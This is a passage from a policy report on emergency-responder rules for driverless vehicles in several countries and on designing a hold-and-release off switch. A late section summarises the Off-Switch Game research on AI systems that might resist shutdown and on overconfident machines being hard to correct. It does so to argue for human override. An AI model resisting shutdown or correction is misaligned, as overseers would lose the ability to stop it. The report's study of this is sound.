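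Texas opened an online complaint form when enforcement began, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). A fire department that uses the form should describe how the delay could have harmed a patient, because the Texas DMV says it is unlikely to act on anything less serious. There seem to be no published cases of Texas suspending an operator for blocking an emergency crew.

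### What Texas cities can still do

Texas cities can't regulate driverless vehicles, so Austin and Dallas asked the state to include their requests in its rules. Texas DMV's *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) lists these requests and the department's replies. Austin wanted classroom, hands-on and simulated training before a company launched. It also asked for a 24-hour contact for setting up exclusion zones, a sticker on each car with a QR code linking to the responder plan, and a warning when a vehicle has no driver controls. The department replied that each request was outside its authority.

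Dallas asked for a standard for responder plans. The department answered that such rules were a matter for the Public Safety Commission, which oversees the state police. The department did make one change at Austin's request, clarifying that companies must report each vehicle they add.

The refusals may be legally correct, since the legislature gave the department a narrow role. But they leave responders with whatever each company chooses to offer. Waymo offers a hotline and training. A smaller company could offer much less and still be authorised.

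Police can still ticket a driverless vehicle for a traffic violation, and by law the citation goes to the authorisation holder. An officer could presumably ticket a robotaxi for failing to yield to an ambulance, as with a human driver. Between August 2025 and early March 2026, the Austin school district's police gave Waymo 25 tickets for illegally passing school buses, The Texas Tribune reported. Waymo paid each one on time, but the violations continued. The district also asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

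Federal investigators were also looking into the cars by the time Waymo recalled its software in December, so it's hard to say how much the tickets contributed. They were probably more useful as a dated record of violations than as a punishment.

Cities can also prepare. San Antonio's police and fire departments had quick-reference guides by March 2026. Dallas told the Tribune that month that its emergency officials were still working out their procedures.

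### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), which Representative Kevin Mullin of California announced on July 28, would apply the same minimum rules in every state. The rules resemble California's but would take effect in stages.

| Latest date after the bill becomes law | What would apply |
|---|---|
| 90 days | A hotline, open at all times, that answers responders within 30 seconds |
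| 180 days | Response guides filed with the US transport secretary, and orders to keep driverless vehicles out of an area |
| 2 years | A federal standard for how responders can move, disable, immobilise and tow the vehicles |
| 3 years | Companies can't run vehicles that don't meet the standard |
| 4 years | The same, for vehicles already on the road that received an exemption |

Each company would have to write a full guide and a short rescue sheet for use at the scene, both in a common format. The government would put them on a public website that works on a phone. This would clear up much of the confusion caused by differences between companies' plans.

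The geofencing rule in Mullin's bill is stricter than California's, which only limits how long an operator can take to pass an order on. Under the bill, the cars themselves would have to comply within two minutes of an official issuing the order, though a car already inside the area could keep moving in order to leave. An order could last up to 72 hours, and officials could end it early or reissue it. The bill also lets the transport secretary set up a different process for complying, so the final rule could be weaker.

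The bill would let more people use the hotline than California law does. It uses a federal definition of "second responder" that covers workers who tow vehicles or restore services after an emergency, so a utility crew could call the company directly.

But the bill doesn't require anyone to come to the scene. A company that broke the main rules would face the existing civil penalties for vehicle-safety violations, which can exceed $20,000 each. That money would go to the federal government, and a city would get nothing for its crews' time.

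Waymo and San Francisco's mayor and fire chief support the bill, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The chief, Dean Crispen, said that "a lot of these things are already in place" in the city, which helps explain Waymo's support, since the bill would mostly make its competitors catch up. The bill would help responders most in states that have no answering deadline, such as Texas.

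The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Rep. Kevin Mullin's earlier AV Safety Data Act would require companies to report their mileage, any unplanned stops and how those stops affect police, first responders and transit, according to his office. The two bills would work well together because national figures would show whether the hotline and the geofencing orders were reducing obstructions.

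A much broader bill, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), could matter more. It would change NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles, and the April version would override state laws. If Congress passed that version without Mullin's provisions, California's responders could lose the requirement that their calls be answered within 30 seconds and get no federal replacement. NHTSA could also act without a new law. In July the administration was already working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Better driving would prevent some obstructions, but someone would still have to answer responders' calls about the rest.

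### Germany: a named role with a stop control

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve its proposed manoeuvres. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the people inside and take steps to keep traffic safe.

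When deactivated, the vehicle has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, so a supervisor who switches off a moving car should get a controlled stop. Fire crews also need the street clear, and a safely stopped car can still block it. The Act doesn't set a time limit for answering responders or sending somebody to the vehicle.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, has to make sure the supervisor's work gets done. Under the country's ordinary rules, the keeper is also liable for injuries and property damage the vehicle causes, generally without proof of fault.

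German fire services may also find it easier to recover their costs than American ones. Under Baden-Württemberg's fire service law, for example, municipalities are to seek the cost of a call-out from a vehicle's keeper if the vehicle's operation caused the call-out. This would seem to cover a call-out to move a robotaxi, but it might not apply when a robotaxi blocks firefighters on the way to a house fire, because the fire caused the call-out.

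There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a German technical supervisor dealing with a driverless car that blocked an emergency crew.

### Japan: somebody has to go

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023, with permits from each prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who can work remotely, and staff who can go to the vehicle. After an accident, the supervisor must immediately alert the fire service and send those staff to the scene, where they must deal with any danger on the road.

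Japan's duty to send staff to an accident is the closest foreign equivalent to the technician rule that California will introduce in 2028. Japan made the duty part of its permit system from the start, so a company has to plan how it will send staff before it carries its first passenger. But because the duty follows an accident, a car that blocks a fire engine without touching anything may not trigger it. The law also sets no arrival time.

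The commission can suspend or revoke a permit. After an accident, the local police chief can also suspend it provisionally for up to 30 days, and can do so much faster than the Texas process allows.

Japan's system has had one small test. In October 2023, a driverless cart in the town of Eiheiji touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until the following March, a strong reaction to a minor collision. Slow carts in a small town don't show how the system would cope with hundreds of robotaxis in Tokyo.

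### The United Kingdom: licences still to come

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator will oversee each journey that has no driver in charge, and will be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The details, including any response times, depend on regulations. The government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, and to start operator licensing in the second half of 2027.

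The Act gives local authorities more say than Texas does. A driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, and the government must consult affected emergency services before it grants a permit. A fire service can therefore ask for a phone number, a drill and an arrival time before the cars start operating.

The government will also be able to fine operators and order them to put right any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance they cause. "Inconvenience" might cover a delayed bus or a blocked fire crew, but nobody has tested this. The Waymo that drove through police tape in Harlesden had a human driver, so the operator rules wouldn't have applied.

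### China: a staffing ratio

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff if the city agrees. Operators must have at least one remote staff member for every three cars. California legislators proposed the same ratio in 2026 and then dropped it.

The Wuhan failure suggests that requiring a ratio of remote staff to cars isn't enough. At one to three, the 100 or more cars that stopped would have had at least 33 remote staff, but the staff wouldn't have helped if the cars had lost their connection. It isn't clear whether Baidu met the ratio that night.

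City rules deal with compensation. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car pays for the damage if the car is at fault in an accident. Such a rule wouldn't necessarily cover the hours Wuhan's police spent clearing the roads.

### The laws side by side

| Place | Who must answer | Who must attend | Who may order a stop | Who pays | Tested by a real incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
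| California | Operator, within 30 seconds | Operator's technician, from July 2028 | Responders, for a car or an area; the state DMV, for a fleet | City, for crew time; operator, for penalties from 2028 | Partly; the 2028 duties exist only on paper |
| Texas | A support specialist, with no deadline | Nobody, for a stall | Police, at the roadside; the Texas DMV, after notice and review | City, for crew time; operator, for tickets | Yes, in Dallas, but apparently not the power to suspend |
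| Mullin bill | Operator, within 30 seconds | Nobody | Responders and public agencies, for an area | City, for crew time; operator, for federal penalties | No, only a bill |
| Germany | Technical supervisor, with no deadline for responders | No fixed duty to send someone | Technical supervisor, for a vehicle; authorities, for a permit | Keeper, for damage and, in some states, certain call-outs | Apparently not by a blocked emergency crew |
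| Japan | Permit holder's supervisor | Permit holder's staff, after an accident | Police and the public safety commission | Mainly the permit holder or its insurer, for damage | Once, in a minor collision |
| United Kingdom | Licensed operator, with details to come | Left to regulations | Police, for a vehicle; the government, for a licence | Operator, through fines and orders to put harm right | No |
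| China | Remote safety staff, at least one per three taxis | Varies by city | Police and city authorities | Owner or manager, for damage in Shenzhen | Yes, in Wuhan, where police had to help passengers |

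## What the record implies for the design of an off switch

Most laws on driverless vehicles give somebody the power to stop one. But in most of the cases that delayed emergency crews, the car had already stopped, and an ordinary off switch would not have moved it. The ambulance crew in Austin needed the car to move out of the way. At other times a crew badly needs a car to stay still, so a useful off switch has to do four separate things.

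| Function | What it does | When a crew needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brings a moving vehicle to a controlled halt | A car is driving towards a hose or an officer |
| Hold | Keeps a stopped vehicle still, whatever its software decides | Somebody is under the car or working beside it |
| Release | Lets a person drive, push or tow the vehicle | The car is across the street and remote staff can't shift it |
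| Move away | Gets the vehicle out of the way without anyone on site driving it | The car is blocking a fire station and nobody is free to drive |

Read literally, California's rule for remote staff requires only one of these functions, but a crew may need to hold the vehicle first and release it a minute later.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The hold function is the easiest to overlook, because a stationary car looks safe. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

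| Time after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car is doing 18.6 mph, and its software mistakes the collision for a side impact |
| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, but the car is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
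| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Cruise robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, and it stayed still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. Exponent blamed errors in determining her location, the car's location and which part of the car had hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

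Holding the car still for even 30 seconds would probably have prevented the dragging. Remote staff had video and sound within five seconds of the impact, and one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. But they might not have made the right decision. They apparently described the crash to Cruise as a "minor collision", although they had seen her thrown onto the hood.

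Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision the car detects. He also suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. That seems plausible, since the city had been complaining about blocked streets all summer. Rules that encourage cars to clear the lane quickly could cause another crash like this one. After a collision, the car should stay where it is until a person has checked around and beneath it, even if nobody answers for several minutes.

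Fire and police crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. They had to use the car's voice link to ask Cruise's staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman trapped under it, and the staff answered. If Cruise's staff had been as busy as Waymo's were during the 2025 blackout, the crews would have had to work without knowing whether the car, which had already driven off once with her underneath, would move again.

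### Stop buttons on industrial machines

Factories have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, divides stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises.

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once, so the machine stops in an uncontrolled way.
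- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

If an off switch cuts the power immediately, the machine coasts until friction stops it. A controlled stop (category 1) may be quicker because the motors can work against the machine's momentum, as Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* explains. A moving robotaxi also needs its steering and brakes, so category 1 is the better model for it.

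A robotaxi that has paused in traffic is in something like a category 2 stop, with its motors ready and only software keeping it still. Emergency stops in factories have to be category 0 or 1. The Machinery Regulation of the European Union (2026) allows a machine to stop with its power on for operational reasons, but requires the stop to be monitored and maintained. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, but if it did, Cruise would have had difficulty justifying a stop that lasted 0.05 seconds.

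ISO's standard for emergency stops, *Safety of machinery* (2015), describes a good hold. One human action starts it, and it lasts until somebody deliberately resets it. After the reset, the machine stays stopped until someone restarts it.

That last rule prevents accidents in which a machine starts moving again by itself once whatever stopped it is gone. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a worker who cleaned a dirty sensor on a robot system that was still in automatic mode. Cleaning the sensor let the robot resume its programme, and it struck the worker. Similarly, a robotaxi that has stopped for a firefighter at a fire scene could drive on when the firefighter steps aside to fetch a tool, because its software detects a clear path.

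ISO also says that a person deciding whether to press the button shouldn't have to think about what else it will do. A responder cutting the 12-volt cables on a Waymo Jaguar does have to think about this, because it may lock the car in Park in the middle of the road. A hold should set the brakes and cut power to the wheels but leave the doors, lights, cameras and voice link working. It should also leave a way to put the car in neutral. Similarly, ISO doesn't let an emergency stop interfere with the release of people trapped in a machine.

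Factory rules are a weaker guide to the "stop" function. A stopped press rarely endangers anyone, but passengers can be killed if their car stops on a railway crossing. The EU regulation exempts the driving of mobile machines from its general stopping rules and sets separate rules for their brakes.

### Why firefighters can work any elevator

Elevators are probably the closest precedent, because firefighters need to take control of machines from many manufacturers in buildings they have never visited. The American elevator code, ASME A17.1, gives firefighters two modes of control. In Phase I, a key or a smoke detector sends the elevators to a designated floor. In Phase II, a firefighter inside an elevator uses a key to control it.

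The switch inside the elevator has positions for "off", "hold" and "on". In "hold", the elevator stays at its floor with the doors open while the firefighter searches for people. Elevator engineers thus recognized long ago that firefighters need a "hold" setting separate from "off".

The code makers standardised these controls so that one procedure would work on any make of elevator, according to Elevator World's *Elevators for Fire Service Access and Occupant Evacuation*. A committee spent several years designing the common "FIRE OPERATION" panel that entered the code in 2004, but it applied only where local authorities adopted that edition, according to Fire Engineering's *Operating Elevator Cars During a Building Fire*.

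Local authorities filled some of the gaps. Sedgwick County, Kansas, required existing elevators to use the same key as new ones, and gave contractors until each elevator's 2023 safety test to make the change. The City of Chicago's *Elevator emergency operations* also requires a standard key. A common control is therefore still worth pursuing even with fleets already on the road, though changing a lock is much easier than changing a car.

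An elevator normally won't move when it is overloaded, but New York City's *Emergency operation and signaling devices* does not allow any device that measures load to prevent firefighters from using it. Robotaxi makers will also have to decide when an automatic safety check can override a human command. A robotaxi's software can reject a remote instruction if it finds no safe path. That makes sense when the car will be driving itself, since the software may have detected a cyclist whom the remote assistant missed, but not for a hold or a release, because the car isn't driving in either case.

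Elevator keys also show how access spreads. On some building sites, authorised staff gave firefighters' keys to contractors, who used the emergency switch to hold elevators at a floor, according to AEDARSA's *Use of Elevator Security Keys for Construction Use Elevators* (2022). The contractors did this for convenience, not for any criminal purpose. TSSA's *Firefighters' Emergency Operation Checklist* tells inspectors to check that only authorised, emergency and elevator staff can get the keys. A key that every fire engine in the country carries will still reach other people eventually, so the key alone shouldn't be enough to let someone drive a robotaxi away.

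### Rooftop solar and a limit that inspectors can measure

Solar panels produce electricity whenever the sun shines, so a firefighter cutting through a roof can't make them safe by switching off the building's supply. Section 690.12 of the US National Electrical Code therefore requires a way to shut them down rapidly. Within 30 seconds of the shutdown switch being used, the voltage in wiring more than a foot outside the array must generally fall to 30 volts or less. Inside the array the usual limit is 80 volts, though the code allows some alternatives. On a house, the switch has to be outdoors and easy to reach.

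The rule works well because it specifies a result and a time. An inspector can measure volts and seconds without understanding the electronics, and manufacturers can compete to find the cheapest way to comply. The rules for robotaxis mostly regulate effort rather than results; California's 30-second limit, for example, covers only answering the phone.

An equivalent rule might require a stationary car to stop being able to drive itself within one second of someone setting the hold, and require that a responder be able to drive or push it within 15 seconds of asking. These figures are suggestions, and a regulator should test them with real crews before adopting them.

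Many solar systems also shut down if they stop receiving a signal that permits them to run. This is a good design for rooftop panels because a mistaken shutdown only loses the owner some electricity, but a car that shut down by mistake in the fast lane of a ring road could cause a crash.

### Traffic cones and the cost of misuse

In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel immobilized Cruise and Waymo driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the hoods. The cones worked as an off switch that the companies hadn't intended. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that flashed its orange lights and would not move until someone removed the cone. The group wanted to influence a state vote on expanding the robotaxi services.

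Mission Local (2023) reported that four cyclists stopped three cars this way one Saturday night, and that they had stopped about ten on their most successful night that week. The group said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Waymo called the protests vandalism, and the city's transport agency, though critical of the companies, said it didn't endorse disabling the cars.

The cone was a rather good way to hold a car in place. It took one action, needed no phone call, worked on both makes and was visible from across the street, and the car stayed still until somebody deliberately removed the cone. Crews shouldn't rely on a cone today, since neither company explained why it worked and their software has changed many times since. But its past success suggests that a simple, universal hold is technically possible.

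The protests also give a rough idea of how much disruption an open hold would cause. If protesters stopped ten cars on a successful night, for ten minutes each, the companies lost 100 minutes of driving. Someone has to go to each car to stop it, so the damage can't grow very fast. By contrast, someone who broke into a control for the whole fleet could stop Waymo's 1,200 or so San Francisco cars at once.

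Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so a hold button on the outside would give troublemakers little new power. The serious danger is to passengers, because someone who wanted to rob or threaten them could press the button and then step away from the front of the car while it stayed stopped. People outside can't always tell whether a car is occupied. Safe Street Rebel tried to avoid cars with passengers, but once approached a Waymo with dark windows and heard a woman inside swear at them.

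### Who should control what

Anyone at the vehicle should be able to hold it in place, but releasing it to be driven should require proof of identity, because a thief could use that function too. The badge check that delayed a deputy in Dallas would then apply only to the release, and an electronic pass could replace the spoken badge number. An agency could cancel a lost pass, which it can't do with a metal key.

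| Function | Person at the vehicle | Company's remote staff | Public agency elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone, by hand signal or obstruction | Yes | By asking the company |
| Hold | Anyone, with one action | Yes | By asking the company |
| Release | Responders with a pass, and company technicians | Yes, after a check | Dispatchers could vouch for a responder |
| Move away | Responders can direct it | Yes, if they can see all round the car | By an order covering an area |

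Control at the vehicle is faster and doesn't depend on a call centre. Remote control is better when nobody is nearby, and a remote assistant may know why the car stopped. A crew needs both, but they can conflict, for example if an assistant restarts a car while a paramedic is leaning into it. A hold that someone sets at the vehicle should therefore override every remote command.

A hold on one car should affect only that car. Under the EU regulation, a remote control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine, which is sensible because several identical cars may be on the same street. A fleet-wide command is also useful, but it should send the cars to park, because stopping them all where they are would repeat the Wuhan failure.

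A responder's hold on a vehicle should end only when a responder ends it or tells the company to. Factory workers who repair a machine often follow a similar rule, putting their own padlock on its power switch so that nobody else can start it. Holds set by the public need a different rule, because otherwise each prank would require a visit from a technician. Remote staff could clear these holds after checking the cameras and speaking to anyone nearby. They should first ask why the person stopped the car, since a bystander may be the only one who has noticed a child underneath.

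**When the network is down.** On June 28, 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with the company's servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. It was one of at least four such failures in a couple of months that left cars unable to move for long periods. A car should be able to leave a traffic lane and park without outside help. Hold and release should also work without a connection, because the emergency that brings a crew to the car may have taken down the phone network. An electronic pass can work offline, as many hotel keys do, though the car might accept a cancelled pass until it reconnects.

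The European Union is stricter with autonomous mobile machines. If such a machine has a remote supervisory function, it may operate only when that function is active. This is reasonable in a fenced quarry, where a stopped machine is in nobody's way, but under the same rule a city fleet would block traffic whenever its network failed.

The vehicle should log who set or cleared each hold, who asked for a release, when the vehicle responded and any command that its software rejected. Recording also has to continue until someone closes the incident. Cruise's remote centre received a three-second video and then a 14-second one, and neither showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

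Somebody outside the company also needs the record. The state DMV said that Cruise didn't tell it about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise later published the findings of an outside review, which concluded that the company had played, or tried to play, the full video but hadn't pointed out what it showed. By the time of that meeting, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging. This dispute would have been much shorter if the regulator had automatically received a copy of the record. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to keep logs of interventions for five years, but only to prove compliance if an authority asks, which would do little for an injured pedestrian.

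California's immobilisation reports are a start. The California State Assembly paper gives the cone protests as an example of immobilisation. But the reports' listed items don't include who immobilised the car or who allowed it to restart.

### What a common control would need

A common control for robotaxis needs the same location, labels and lights on every make. Above all, each setting has to do the same thing. The control could be a covered switch on each side of the vehicle, with positions for "drive", "hold" and "release". Anyone could turn it to "hold", but "release" would need a responder's pass. The switch should be hard to move by accident. For elevators, ASME (2007) requires a key switch that changes position only through deliberate action.

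Kodiak's trucks already have an outside switch that prevents a launch, but it is on only one side of the truck and doesn't release the truck for manual driving. On a vehicle without a steering wheel, the switch could instead shift the vehicle into neutral and release its parking brake. That would solve the problem with Zoox's vehicle, which even the company's own crew needs skates to tow.

Companies probably won't agree on a common procedure by themselves, because each has already paid for its own and fire departments would get most of the benefit. California's override duty exempts vehicles without an override, so it doesn't give companies a reason to adopt a shared design either. A federal standard would be the most natural solution, because NHTSA already regulates vehicle equipment and a state design rule might conflict with federal law.

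Cost doesn't look like a major obstacle. If parts and labour came to $500 a car, which is only a guess, fitting Waymo's 4,000 cars would cost $2 million. A stronger objection is that a flaw in a switch shared by every make would affect them all at once. The switch should therefore have as little power over the car as possible and no connection that allows remote operation.

### The Off-Switch Game

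This leaves open when a car should wait for a person and when it should act by itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of that choice. It concerns future AI systems that might resist being switched off because they can't achieve their goals once off. Robotaxis don't seem to resist, but the model also fits a car deciding whether to ask for help.

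In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of turning out well, worth +10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
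- Deferring to a perfectly informed human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The researchers proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. The gain comes from the human's information, so the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

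This is a problem for a car that is certain and wrong. Suppose the Cruise car had put the chance of a bad outcome from pulling over at one in a thousand. With the same payoffs, acting would be worth 9.97 and deferring 9.99, so the benefit of asking would be only 0.02. The harm from a few seconds' delay could easily exceed that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. A hold after a collision should therefore be a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the car's own estimate of the risk.

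Deferring to people is less valuable when they make mistakes. If the human in the example gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, deferring is worth 4.6, and if the error rate is above about 43%, deferring is worse than switching off. The paper gives the case of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. The model also has only one human, while a stuck robotaxi may have to deal with a passenger, a fire captain and a protester who want different things.

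Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with a human who has incomplete information, as a remote assistant usually does when looking at a street through a car's cameras.

### Adding a cost of waiting

Switching off a vehicle that is blocking an ambulance can do harm, and so can waiting, but the original game treats both as harmless. The following extension is this report's, not the paper's.

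Let *d* be the harm done by a car that stays stopped, and *c* the loss from waiting for an answer. The human is again perfectly informed, and *d* is at most 20.

- Acting at once is still worth −2.
- Switching off is worth −*d*.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−*d*) − *c*, or 6 − 0.4*d* − *c*.

Deferring is best as long as *c* is less than both 6 + 0.6*d* and 8 − 0.4*d*.

| Harm of staying stopped (*d*) | Value of deferring before the cost of waiting | Best alternative | Highest waiting cost worth paying |
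|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Switch off: 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | Either: −2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 4 | Act: −2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | Act: −2 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | Act: −2 | 2 |
| 20 | −2 | Act: −2 | 0 |

If *d* is 15 and each ten seconds of waiting subtracts one point, in these arbitrary units, deferring stops being the best choice after 20 seconds. California gives companies 30 seconds just to answer the phone. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that had asked for confirmation that a dark junction was safe joined a growing queue, so *c* kept rising and asking became a worse choice as the evening went on.

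Acting is still worth −2 in this example, so it is better to improve the other options than to have cars risk acting whenever the queue is long. Faster answers reduce *c*, and stopping at the kerb reduces *d*. A release that works at the vehicle lets the firefighter standing there decide, and they can often see more than anyone in a call centre.

### A checklist for judging a design

A city, regulator or manufacturer could ask these questions about any driverless vehicle. A written promise shouldn't count as a pass if someone can test the answer in a parking lot.

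| Question | What a good design does |
|---|---|
| Can a stranger hold the vehicle still? | One obvious action works, with no phone call or training |
| Does the hold last? | It survives a reboot, a lost connection, a clear path and a remote command |
| What happens after a collision? | The vehicle stays still until a person has checked around and under it |
| Does ending the hold start the vehicle? | No, someone has to give a separate command |
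| Can a crew see which state it is in? | The same lights mean the same thing on every make, and are visible from a safe distance |
| How quickly can a responder get it released? | Within a published number of seconds, including when the network is down |
| What still works during a hold? | Doors, lights, cameras, voice link and a way into neutral |
| What can the software refuse? | Only to drive itself, never to be held or released |
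| What could a thief do with one stolen pass? | Take one car at a time, until the agency cancels the pass |
| What does a fleet-wide stop do? | Sends the cars to park out of traffic |
| Who gets the log? | The regulator, automatically, with video from before the stop until someone closes the incident |
| Has anyone tried it on people who had never seen it? | Police and fire crews have, in the dark and with gloves on, and the results are public |
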